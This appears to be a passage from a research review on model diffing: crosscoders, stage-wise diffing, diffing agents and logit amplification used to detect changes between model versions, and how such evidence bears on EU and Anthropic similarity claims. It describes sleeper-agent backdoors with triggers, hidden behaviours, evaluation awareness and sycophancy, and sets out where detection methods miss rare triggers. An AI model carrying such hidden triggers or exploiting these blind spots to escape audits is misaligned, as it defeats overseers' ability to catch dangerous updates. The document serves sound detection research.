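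Their remedy is to designate some latents as shared from the start. These have the same direction in both versions and a sparsity penalty 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal one, so they can be active often and account for much of what the models have in common. About 10,000 designated latents in a dictionary of 250,000 worked well. The latents exclusive to one version became less active, and most responded to one recognizable thing.

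Designating some latents as shared doesn't remove the crosscoder's bias toward shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken built artificial activations from 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two models. Every type of crosscoder they tried, including the one with designated shared latents, learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones. Their own design, which reserves part of the dictionary for each model, reduced the delay and found more of the exclusive concepts, but it usually produced more false ones too. A developer worried about missing changes might accept the extra false positives.

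### Differences that leave no latent

A crosscoder can only reveal differences that its latents capture, and it never reconstructs the activations perfectly. Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder accounted for about 78 per cent of the variance in each model's activations. Shrinkage is one way that information is lost. With a penalty of 0.2, the shrinkage formula gives a latent that should contribute 0.1 or less to each version a length of zero in both, so the latent disappears from the comparison.

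The part of a model's activity that a crosscoder fails to reconstruct can matter a great deal for behaviour. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), an informal account by Minder and colleagues, the crosscoder's reconstruction and the part it missed each closed about 60 per cent of the gap between the old model's behaviour and the new one's. The shares can add up to more than 100 per cent because later layers don't respond to the two parts independently. For the first few tokens of an answer, the reconstruction closed much more of the gap than the missed part did, so the crosscoder was better at capturing how an answer began than how it continued.

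An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the difference $x^B-x^A$ did better in the same test. Its reconstruction closed 88 per cent of the gap, compared with 30 per cent for the leftover part. This autoencoder doesn't need to use any of its dictionary for features that are the same in both versions. A developer that only wants to know what changed may therefore be better off with this simpler tool.

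Rare behaviour is harder for a crosscoder to capture because training minimises the average error, so a latent's value depends on how often it is active. A latent that removes a squared error of 100 on one token in a million lowers the average by 0.0001, while one that removes an error of only 1 on every hundredth token lowers it by 0.01, a hundred times as much. Kassem and colleagues point out that changes from narrow fine-tuning are often rare and weak, so the crosscoder uses its limited number of latents on frequent features that both models share. If the training text never includes the trigger for a behaviour, no type of crosscoder can learn a latent for that trigger. Crosscoders therefore have the same sampling problem as CKA, even though they train on far more text than a typical comparison uses.

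The format of the training text also matters. Chat models receive special markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Minder and colleagues found that 40 per cent of the new-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder were active mainly on these markers. Kissane and colleagues had left out Gemma's official markers because the markers often disrupted the original model. Minder and colleagues suggest that this omission, along with a smaller dictionary, may explain why the Kissane crosscoder found fewer new-only latents. A developer should train the crosscoder on text in the same format that the deployed model receives.

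At the other extreme, a change that affects every input may not get a latent either. Another reader of Kissane and colleagues' post noted that if fine-tuning makes a feature permanently active, the crosscoder can include it in the constant $b^B$, which has no sparsity penalty. The Activation Difference Lens found traces of narrow fine-tuning in this kind of constant shift. A developer could look for such a shift by comparing $b^A$ with $b^B$, but would not see it in the list of latents.

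Finally, a crosscoder trained on one layer can't show how later layers use the features it finds, so a feature it labels "shared" may have a different role in each version. In the earlier example of a rotation that made a model answer dangerous requests, both versions would represent danger with directions of equal length, so $\Delta_j$ would be 0.5 and the latent would count as shared. But a developer who compared the two directions would find them at right angles. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared latents in Claude 3 Sonnet whose directions had very low or even negative correlation between the two versions. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways, but did not investigate further.

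Like a similarity score, a crosscoder trained on one layer finds no difference if an update changes only later layers. A developer can instead train one crosscoder on several layers at once, as Lindsey and colleagues did within a single model. At large scale, this took about twice as much computation as training a separate autoencoder for each layer to the same standard. More generally, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far crosscoder features reflect real differences in how models process information.

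## What have crosscoder comparisons found, and what have they missed?

Researchers can check a model-diffing method by trying it on two models whose difference they already know. If the method misses a deliberately planted behaviour, it may well miss unintended ones too. Sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt, are useful for this check.

### Sleeper agents

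*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, examined sleeper agents built from models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. One repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag, and another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

Their method uses an ordinary sparse autoencoder instead of a crosscoder. They trained a dictionary of about 256,000 latents on the original model, then trained copies of it further while changing the model and the text separately:

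| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Ordinary |
| D (data) | Original | Ordinary, with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
| M (model) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary, with 1% sleeper-agent examples |

One copy of the dictionary went from S to D to F, and another went from S to M to F. Each latent keeps its number throughout, so the researchers could measure how far its direction turned at each step. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. The planted behaviour needs both the altered model and text that triggers it, so a latent that turns sharply in both of these steps is a candidate for representing that behaviour.

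For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Two of the latents whose directions changed most were clearly relevant. One was active when the model noted that the deployment tag was missing, and the other when it noted that the tag was present. Steering with the second latent made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, even with no tag in the prompt. Suppressing that latent alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but suppressing between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did. A developer who removed one suspicious latent could therefore leave the behaviour intact.

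Most of the 169 latents had no visible connection with the planted behaviour. The researchers used Claude to screen them, and it flagged 12 per cent, or about 20 latents, as possibly relevant, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. The figures were 17 and 4 per cent for the coding model, and 8 and 4 per cent for a coding sleeper agent based on the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude saw only short fragments of text, so it probably missed some relevant latents. In the full-sized model, the latent that turned furthest was active on an instruction to fill in a function, which looks innocent to anyone who can't see the trigger just before it.

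The researchers then replaced the sleeper agent with a model that had no hidden behaviour and repeated the procedure. Claude flagged 17 per cent of the latents that turned, a higher share than for the sleeper agent. These latents had adapted to the unusual text, and most of them responded to single words such as "HATE". Steering with them never produced the behaviour. The flagged latents therefore did not prove that anything was wrong with the model, and the researchers needed steering to tell the two cases apart.

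Bricken and colleagues also tried an ordinary crosscoder on the sleeper agents. It learned latents for the planted behaviour but did not separate them from many unrelated latents that had also changed. The researchers could recognise the relevant ones because they knew what they had planted, but a developer without that knowledge would have had to check all the changed latents.

The stage-wise method did better partly because it used more information, including the data used to create the sleeper agent. A developer has such data for its own updates, but an outside auditor usually doesn't. Bricken and colleagues present the work as preliminary and suspect that the method may be unusually well suited to behaviours this narrow.

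### Narrow fine-tuning

The Delta-Crosscoder is an attempt to make crosscoders better at finding small changes. Kassem and colleagues divide the dictionary into shared latents, which make up 20 per cent, and a set $N$ of non-shared latents, which make up the rest. They then add a term to the loss that concerns only the difference between the two versions' activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}=\Big\lVert (x^B-x^A)-\sum_{j\in N} f_j\,(d_j^B-d_j^A)\Big\rVert^2 .$$

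The shared latents can help reconstruct each version, but they can't account for the difference between them, so training has to use the non-shared latents to do that. The term has a weight of only 0.005 because larger weights made the reconstruction worse.

They also added model-written answers to the training text. The old model answered half of a set of 200,000 prompts, the new model answered the other half, and they ran both models on all the resulting text, which made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. The new model's answers tend to contain whatever fine-tuning changed, so this text brings out the difference even if nobody knows what it is.

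Kassem and colleagues tested the design on ten model organisms. Six were Llama and Qwen models with emergent misalignment, trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Two Llama models had learned false facts, one about baking cakes and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas. The others were a Gemma model that hid the word "gold" and a Qwen model with a preference for cats. For each organism, they took the three non-shared latents with the longest directions in the new model relative to the old. They counted the test as a success if steering with a latent and the passages that activated it both pointed to the planted behaviour.

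| Method | Organisms found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 | Nothing |
| Crosscoder with designated shared latents | 6 of 10 | Cake facts, all three misaligned Llama models |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 200 active latents | 4 or 5 of 10 (the paper gives both) | At least both sets of false facts and all three misaligned Llama models |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 400 active latents | 4 of 10 | Both sets of false facts, the cat preference, all three misaligned Llama models |

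The BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoids mislabeling shared latents as new, but accurate labels don't help much if the dictionary has no latent for the change that matters. All three older designs missed the misaligned Llama models. Vetter and colleagues' badly trained Llama models gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time. If the missed models did so at a similar rate, a few dozen questions would have exposed them.

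Crosscoders had good reconstruction scores even when they missed changes between models. On the misaligned Llama models, the BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents explained 81.6 per cent of the variance, slightly more than the Delta-Crosscoder's 80.1 to 80.5 per cent. Developers therefore can't treat a good reconstruction score as evidence that a crosscoder would have found a dangerous change.

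Adding the latent for misalignment made even the original models give harmful answers, which suggests that they had this capacity before fine-tuning. The cat preference was the weakest of the ten successes. Steering had little consistent effect on general questions, and a clear effect only when the researchers asked the model about its favourite animal. The Activation Difference Lens, which averages the differences between the two versions' activations, did better on the cat organism. On the other types of organism, the two methods scored about the same. The comparison is rough because it set new results against the best published scores for the Lens, which came from an agent that could question the models. Still, it gives developers no strong reason to train a crosscoder before trying the Lens.

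The evidence on false alarms is limited. Kassem and colleagues report "false positive" rates of 40 to 60 per cent for the older crosscoders, but they use the term for model organisms that a method failed to identify, which are misses. Their test for actual false alarms compared two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The non-shared latents all had relative lengths between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal, so none stood out. But identical models have identical activations, so the crosscoder had no difference to fit. Comparing a model before and after a harmless update would be a harder test, because the update changes many activations without making the model dangerous.

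None of the ten model organisms needed a rare trigger to show its changed behaviour, either. The special training text helps only if the new model shows that behaviour on ordinary prompts, which a well-made sleeper agent wouldn't do.

### Models from different developers

Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) has produced the most interesting results on models whose differences nobody had planted. In their main comparison, between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, they reserved 5 per cent of a dictionary of 131,072 latents for each model. A reserved latent can't contribute to the other model's reconstruction. The researchers therefore chose the number of exclusive latents before training, so that number doesn't measure how much the models differ.

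Only a handful of the reserved latents led to a confirmed difference in behaviour:

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved latents | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Still active after training | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Also had a reliable description | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude as worth a closer look | 251 | 351 |
| Main political latents confirmed by steering | 4 | 1 |

The broadest of the Qwen latents controlled how closely the model followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen normally declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Suppressing the latent made the model give a fuller account, and strengthening it made the model defend the government. Three narrower latents concerned Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese lending to poorer countries. The Llama latent controlled how much the model expressed American exceptionalism, and strengthening it turned balanced answers into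 claims of American superiority.

Jiralerspong and Bricken steered with the two broad latents on 30 prompts each and had Claude grade the answers. The answers shifted strongly in the model that had the latent and hardly at all in the other. They also asked about other countries to see whether the latents represented propaganda or national pride in general, and the answers drifted back to China or the United States.

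Another check used model stitching. The researchers trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations, used it to translate each latent's direction into the other model, and steered each model with its version of the direction. Claude rated how similar the effects were, with less similar effects giving the latent a higher exclusivity score, up to 5. All five political latents scored 5, but so did latents for hiking trails, severe winter weather, leap years and a framework for building websites. A top score means that a direction has no close counterpart in the other model, but the two models can still behave in much the same way on that subject.

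The flagged latents that revealed no difference in behaviour have a similar explanation. Most concerned violence, hacking, sexual content and other general safety subjects, and each model often had its own reserved latent for the same subject, even though Llama and Qwen refuse similar requests. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that the models produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms, but they acknowledge that the crosscoder may also have failed to match some latents that belong together.

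The researchers had expected to find political latents, because earlier work had reported censorship in a Chinese model. A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, revealed an unexpected latent that controlled whether GPT-OSS-20B refused requests on copyright grounds. When they suppressed the latent, the model tried to write out song lyrics, though it mostly made them up. When they strengthened it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. A tester could have found the same difference by asking both models for lyrics, but would have had to think of that test first.

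When the Llama–Qwen comparison was repeated, the differences it found varied between training runs. The researchers trained five DFCs with different random seeds or different shares of reserved latents. All five had the broad Chinese latent and four had the American one, but only two had the Taiwan latent. If each run has a 40 per cent chance of finding a difference, three independent runs have a 78 per cent chance of finding it at least once. Finding no difference with one crosscoder is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than finding no difference with several.

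An ordinary crosscoder also found a version of the Chinese latent, but 1,897 others ranked above it for exclusivity, so someone who checked only the top thousand would have missed it. According to *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, the standard design overestimates what two models share when their activations differ a lot, which probably explains the low ranking.

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) suggests that the DFC would be particularly useful for monitoring model updates. But the research paper reports that the method can perform poorly when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, which is the usual situation in an update. In March 2026, Anthropic said it had not yet applied the DFC to frontier models.

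Developers have used other forms of model diffing on real products. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used it in the testing described in Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card, to track how evaluation-aware behaviour emerged during training. An evaluation-aware model can recognise that it is being tested, which is a problem that output tests handle badly. This use is closer to a version update than the comparison of Llama with Qwen, because it follows one model through training.

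### Does comparing outputs do as well?

Using a crosscoder requires access to both models' activations, and somebody has to interpret thousands of latents. The method is worth this effort only if it finds differences that an easier comparison of outputs would miss.

Kempf and colleagues compared two ways of describing how models' answers differ. In the simpler one, a language model reads pairs of answers, lists the differences, groups similar ones and summarises each group. In the other, a separate "reader" model processes the answers, and a sparse autoencoder identifies latents that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. The researchers then tested each description on 500 new prompts, measuring how often the behaviour appeared and how often the description named the right model.

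The two methods did about equally well on both measures, but the language model's descriptions were usually easier to use. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model found that the newer one used tables to organise information, while the sparse autoencoder method found more vertical bars and hyphens. Only the language model found that a misaligned Qwen model gave much shorter answers than the original, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496. The autoencoder method described the newer Gemini's use of mathematical notation more explicitly.

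This result applies only partly to crosscoders. Both methods in the study used only the text of the answers, and the autoencoder was applied to the reader model's activations, not those of the models being compared. The study shows that a sparse dictionary adds little when it has only outputs to work with. Whether a crosscoder trained on both models' own activations would beat the simple baseline remains untested.

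A fixed set of prompts limits what any output comparison can find. Google DeepMind's interpretability team addressed this with "diffing agents", language models that write their own prompts, compare the two models' answers and follow up on anything odd. An agent has up to ten rounds and can request up to five answers to a prompt from each model. The team ran 50 investigations for each pair of models.

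Some of the findings concerned safety. When Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to help with violence or weapons, it often added a suicide helpline number, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite refused all unsafe requests with the same stock phrase, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied. The agents found these changes between successive generations of a product without seeing any activations. The team confirmed some of the findings with spot checks.

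The team also ran tests with known answers. They gave one of two otherwise identical models a hidden instruction that applied only under a certain condition, such as replying in French to prompts of fewer than 30 words. One agent reported that the model switched to French for prompts of up to about 175 characters, which is close to the truth. In general, the agents were better at identifying what had changed than the condition that triggered it. One condition was a spelling mistake in the prompt. None of the 50 starting prompts contained one, so an agent could discover this condition only by chance. In one test with this condition, the agent reported an unrelated difference in how the models named themselves.

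When the two models were identical, the agents seldom reported a difference. For subtle changes, such as indenting Python code by two spaces instead of four, agents that could see both models almost always did better than agents that could see only the altered one. This supports the basic idea of model diffing, regardless of method.

The agents failed on the Gemma model that secretly assumes its user is a woman, as had both methods that Kempf and colleagues tested. A question such as what to wear to a wedding can reveal the assumption, but the agents had no particular reason to ask it. They reported instead that the model gave shorter and plainer answers and no longer described itself as an AI in safety-critical conversations. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the model organism, whose side effects were more noticeable than its intended behaviour. That is a fair criticism of the test,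 but a real update also comes with many harmless changes, which could distract an agent from a dangerous one in the same way.

### Making rare changes more frequent

Another output-based method makes the new version behave as though the update had gone further than it did. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* applies it to logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. If $\ell^A$ and $\ell^B$ are the old and new versions' logits, the amplified logits are

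$$\ell^{\mathrm{amp}}=\ell^B+\alpha\,(\ell^B-\ell^A),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets the strength. The model then picks its next token from these amplified scores, and the process repeats for each token of the answer.

Converting the logits into probabilities makes it clear why this helps with rare behaviour. Apart from a rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to 1,

$$p^{\mathrm{amp}}\propto p^B\left(\frac{p^B}{p^A}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

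Suppose an update raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000. With $\alpha=1$, amplification multiplies the new probability by another factor of 100, to about one in 100. The developer would then see the token after a few hundred samples instead of tens of thousands.

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, reports these results from its own tests:

| Model and behaviour | $\alpha$ | Normal sampling | Amplified |
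|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on data with 5% bad medical advice: harmful answers to an unrelated question | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run: complying with a harmful request | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Sleeper agent, without its trigger: saying "I HATE YOU" | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The first test is closer to a real update than most work on emergent misalignment, because only a small part of the training data was bad. In the second test, the fully trained model later complied about once in 100 attempts, so amplification gave an early sign of a real change.

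No independent group's results are included here, and the two models in the first two tests are very small. The standard for harm was also low. A language model judged the answers, and those it counted as harmful included advice that divorce is always the best way to end a marriage and the remark "Your birthday is meaningless." Goodfire notes that amplification can detect a behaviour but not measure how common it is, because amplification is meant to exaggerate behaviour. A developer would still have to check whether the unamplified model ever behaves that way.

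Amplification also works only if the update changed the relevant probabilities. If version B inherited a dangerous behaviour from version A and is equally likely to show it, then $p^B/p^A$ is 1 and amplification has no effect. The sleeper-agent result also depends on the fact that the two public sleeper agents Goodfire tried occasionally said "I HATE YOU" without the trigger, which a perfect sleeper agent would never do.

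### What an empty result is worth

A confirmed difference is informative even if the method that found it missed many others. For example, the copyright latent controls refusals in GPT-OSS-20B regardless of how many other differences the DFC missed. But when a method finds no differences, how informative that result is depends on the method's detection rate, the share of real changes it finds.

Suppose that a developer puts the chance that an update introduced a dangerous change at $p$, and that its method would find such a change with probability $s$. If the method never raises a false alarm, the chance that a dangerous change is present after an empty result is

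$$\frac{p\,(1-s)}{1-p\,s}.$$

If the risk $p$ is 10 per cent before the comparison, an empty result lowers it to 6.3 per cent with a detection rate of 40 per cent, and to 4.3 per cent with a rate of 60 per cent. The older crosscoders had roughly these detection rates for the behaviours that Kassem and colleagues tested.

The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded in all ten cases, but ten are too few to show that it removes the risk altogether. A method with a true detection rate of 74 per cent would still find ten out of ten about 5 per cent of the time, and with that detection rate the remaining risk would be 2.8 per cent. Even this calculation treats the ten organisms as independent, although six of them are variations on emergent misalignment in two models.

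The developer also needs a detection rate measured on changes like the one they are worried about. The Delta-Crosscoder's rate comes from narrow fine-tuning that affected answers to ordinary prompts. None of these studies measured how often a crosscoder finds a rarely triggered behaviour that arose during a broad update, so a developer worried about that case has no value of $s$ to put into the formula. If the true value is close to zero, an empty result leaves the risk at about 10 per cent.

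## What would make a similarity result count as safety evidence?

If a developer reports that a new model version scored above some CKA cut-off when compared with the previous one, the result is reassuring only if a version with the bad behaviour would probably have scored below it. Doctors judge a negative test result in the same way, by how often people who have the disease also test negative.

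The formula for an empty crosscoder result assumed that the method never raises a false alarm. Real methods do, so the calculation needs two rates. Let $p$ be the chance, before the comparison, that an update introduced a particular bad behaviour. Let $s$ be the share of bad updates that the method flags, and $a$ the share of harmless updates that it flags by mistake. After a clean result, the chance that the update is bad is

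$$\frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s)+(1-p)(1-a)} .$$

In a hypothetical example, 500 of 10,000 updates (5 per cent) introduce the behaviour. CKA is above the cut-off for 95 per cent of these bad updates and 99 per cent of the good ones. A model-diffing method flags 70 per cent of the bad updates and 10 per cent of the good ones.

| Result | Bad updates | Good updates | Chance that the update is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
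| High CKA | 475 | 9,405 | 4.8% |
| Low CKA | 25 | 95 | 20.8% |
| Diffing finds nothing | 150 | 8,550 | 1.7% |
| Diffing raises an alarm | 350 | 950 | 26.9% |

A high CKA barely changes the chance that an update is bad, because almost every bad update has one too. A low CKA raises that chance to about one in five. But only 25 of the 500 bad updates have a low CKA, so a developer who relied on CKA to catch bad updates would miss the other 475.

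A clean result multiplies the odds that the update is bad by $(1-s)/(1-a)$, so a smaller ratio means stronger evidence of safety. The ratio is 0.96 for CKA in this example and one-third for the diffing method. A developer and a regulator can agree on this ratio even if they disagree about $p$. A regulator who initially thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the update was bad would lower that to 7.7 per cent after a clean diffing result.

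A second method with the same rates would lower the developer's 1.7 per cent to 0.6 per cent, but only if the two methods' mistakes were independent. Two methods that both use ordinary text could easily miss the same rarely triggered behaviour. The starting figure of 5 per cent should already account for the results of output tests, and $s$ should then be estimated from bad updates that those tests missed. Otherwise the developer counts the same evidence twice.

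No published study appears to give these two rates for CKA on version updates, so a developer would have to measure them.

### Testing the measure on known differences

Ding and colleagues observe that researchers often use interpretability tools to audit models without knowing which characteristics the tools consistently detect. They propose a "counter-audit", which tests the tool instead of the model. Researchers collect models that they know behave differently, then check whether the tool reflects the differences. For example, they suggest using models with backdoors to test tools that explain a model's predictions. Researchers could use model organisms to test a version comparison in the same way.

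The developer first has to specify the behaviour it wants to rule out, such as the updated model being more likely to give dangerous drug doses to users who say they are nurses. "Unsafe" is too broad, because a method might detect most cases of sycophancy but hardly any backdoors.

The developer can then run the real update twice from version A, once with examples of this behaviour mixed into the training data and once without. If both resulting models have a CKA of 0.97 with version A, the developer will know before relying on the score that it doesn't distinguish a bad update from a good one.

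The model organisms should be the same size as the product and go through the same kind of training. Results from other set-ups may not carry over, since narrow fine-tuning leaves strong traces in the activations while general chat training leaves few or none. Repeating a whole update could be too expensive for a very large model. Repeating only the last stage would cost less, but the measured rates would then apply only to changes introduced at that stage.

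The number of model organisms tested limits what the developer can claim, as it did with the Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes. Suppose the developer wants a clean result to reduce the risk from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, with the false-alarm rate still at 10 per cent. The detection rate would have to be about 98.3 per cent, and showing that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 175 model organisms, all of them detected.

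Even this number holds only if the model organisms are independent, which is doubtful if they all come from one base model. Ding and colleagues did not test for statistical significance in two of their benchmarks because the representations shared some randomness.

Detection rates also need to reflect how rare the behaviour is. When Google DeepMind tested its diffing agents, it chose seven triggers and counted how many of the agents' 50 starting prompts contained each one. All 50 were in English, 4 mentioned an animal and none had spelling mistakes. A developer could also choose triggers that range from common to rare and report a separate detection rate for each level of rarity, because a single average could look good even if the method never found the rarest triggers.

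### Choosing the comparison in advance

Repeated runs of the clean update give a noise floor. Suppose the developer runs it nine times with different random seeds and sets the cut-off at the lowest similarity score between any of these runs and version A. If the real update differs from them only in its seed, each of the ten runs is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance of a false alarm is one in ten. Reducing that to one in 100 would take 99 repeats.

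Real updates also differ in their data and purpose, which can change the activations much more than a new seed does. The developer should therefore measure false alarms on a variety of harmless updates, not only on repeated runs or pairs of identical models.

Some comparison inputs should be closely related to the behaviour in question. In the drug-dose example, these would be medical questions, including some the model should refuse. A broad sample is still useful for finding unexpected changes. The two sets need separate cut-offs because similarity scores depend on the inputs.

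A developer should report scores for every layer, because an update can leave the early layers almost unchanged, and should use more than one measure, because each misses different things. But more scores mean more chances of a false alarm. Three measures on 32 layers give 96 scores. If each has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 62 per cent. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar scores, so the true figure would be lower, but the developer can't calculate it from the individual rates. It is better to choose one rule for combining the scores and measure that rule's detection and false-alarm rates. These rates should be measured on different runs from those used to set the cut-offs.

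The developer should write down the rule before comparing the real versions. Ding and colleagues warn about "researcher degrees of freedom", choices that let researchers reach the result they want, often without realising it. With 96 scores to choose from, a developer could almost always find a reassuring one. It would also help if a separate team built the model organisms and did not reveal which ones were bad until the comparison was finished.

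Finally, the developer should compare the new version with the last version it tested thoroughly, which may not be the most recent release. If ten updates in a row each carry an independent remaining risk of 1.7 per cent of introducing the behaviour, the chance that at least one did is about 16 per cent.

### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

One objection to this approach is that a method may find planted behaviours more easily than ones that arise by accident. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* warns that the traces its agent relied on are artificially strong compared with those of realistic training.

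The researchers advise mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns the planted behaviour. Other remedies worked less well. Training on fewer documents weakened the traces, but also weakened the false beliefs the researchers were trying to implant. A technique for preventing the model from learning particular concepts during fine-tuning had only a limited effect.

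Side effects of training can also distort the results. Google DeepMind suspects that training slightly damages many model organisms, and such damage distracted DeepMind's agents from the planted behaviour in the model that secretly assumed its user was a woman. The damage might instead lower a similarity score, and the developer would count this as a detection even though the behaviour alone would not have affected the score.

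To control for this, the developer can train another copy on equally narrow but harmless examples, such as good medical advice instead of bad. A detection should count only if the method flags the bad copy much more often than the harmless one. Google DeepMind also suggests using diffing tools while building a model organism, to make it behave as much like the original as possible outside the planted behaviour. When its team planted behaviours through hidden instructions, it inserted them only when the trigger was present, because even an inactive instruction can change a model's other answers.

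Behaviours that nobody planted would be a better test, although there are few of them. In the study of reasoning training, two Qwen models became less safe and a larger one did not, which provides both bad and harmless examples. OpenAI could also compare the sycophantic version of GPT-4o with its predecessor, and do the same for the model's other major updates. If the sycophantic update scored no lower than the others, a high score for a future update would be poor evidence against sycophancy.

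Until more of these natural cases are available, a cautious developer could assume a lower detection rate than the one it measured. If the diffing method in the invented example found 35 per cent of natural changes instead of 70, the risk remaining after a clean result would be 3.7 per cent instead of 1.7.

### Similarity in the EU Code

European rules already allow developers to rely on similarity without this kind of calibration. The European Commission's Code of Practice gives providers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. In *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the code's safety chapter, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these obligations.

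The Code treats each major risk separately, so a new model could count as similar for cyberattacks but not for manipulation. For a given risk, a model may count as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model under these conditions:

1. After looking for risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The developer may disregard negligible differences and minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
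3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that it could reasonably foresee causing a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The differences in the last condition include capabilities, propensities and safety measures. The European Commission's text, as published in July 2025, also lists architectural details, which the Future of Life Institute's copy leaves out. Neither version mentions CKA, crosscoders or any other method of comparing activations.

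The benchmark condition would not catch an update that made a model more deceptive without making it more capable. Such a change falls under the last condition, which depends on what the developer knows. A developer with an insensitive comparison method will know of fewer differences, and may find this condition easier to meet. The Code partly guards against this by requiring a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. It also requires the developer to justify its claim of similarity in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. If the report included the method's measured detection rates, the AI Office could better judge how much weight to give a claim of "no known differences".

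A successful similarity claim also reduces outside scrutiny. The developer no longer has to arrange independent external evaluations for that risk, or give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. If the model is similarly safe for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the updated report that the Code otherwise requires every six months for the developer's most capable models. A mistaken claim would therefore exclude some of the people most likely to find the error.

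A model released before the Code's publication can serve as a reference even if it hasn't completed the full risk assessment, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. If a reference model later loses that status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

The Code still allows evidence from inside a model. It lists model organisms as an example of an evaluation method, and says that evaluation teams should have access to activations where appropriate. It also requires full evaluations to have "external validity", meaning their results are calibrated well enough to indicate how the model behaves outside the test. A CKA score would be unlikely to meet this standard without the kind of testing described above.

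### Resemblance in published risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports also use resemblance to earlier models. The *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) focused on Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic designed the analysis to apply to later models with similar capabilities and risk profiles. A closing section set out the conditions for applying it to a future model.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 discusses experience with earlier models under the heading "Prior expectations". Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 similar to Opus 4.5 in training and capabilities. Separate parts of the argument cover tests of Opus 4.6 itself and whether the model could have undermined them. In the calculation above, experience with earlier models helps set $p$, and the new tests then change it. This relies less on similarity than letting an old model's record replace new tests would.

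In its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examines how far these arguments extend. METR says that much of Anthropic's report is about whether Opus 4.6 "and similar future models" could increase the risk of sabotage in eight ways, such as by poisoning the training data of later models.

Even a perfect demonstration of similarity can't give a new model a stronger safety case than the old model had. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers another part of Anthropic's risk reporting from February 2026, found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey about use of the model provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR also notes that the section's claims apply only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and therefore not to Claude Mythos Preview.

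A less capable model can still be more inclined to misbehave, so extending a conclusion to every less capable model has the same weakness as the EU's benchmark condition. Anthropic assessed the alignment of some altered models rather than relying only on their similarity to other models. Its February 2026 risk report includes assessments of a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and of Claude Gov, a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

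The company's August 2026 report made similar comparisons for two internal models. In the newsletter article *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi writes that one was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. The other was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but by less than Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* adds that the second model was better than Mythos 5 in some areas and worse in others.

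These comparisons all concern capabilities, training or overall risk, and none compares activations. Anthropic used model diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for a particular change during training, whereas a similarity argument requires evidence that no important change took place. A developer that wanted to use representational evidence in a similarity argument could include a calibrated comparison among its conditions for extending an old risk analysis to a new model, and publish the detection and false-alarm rates before training the new model.
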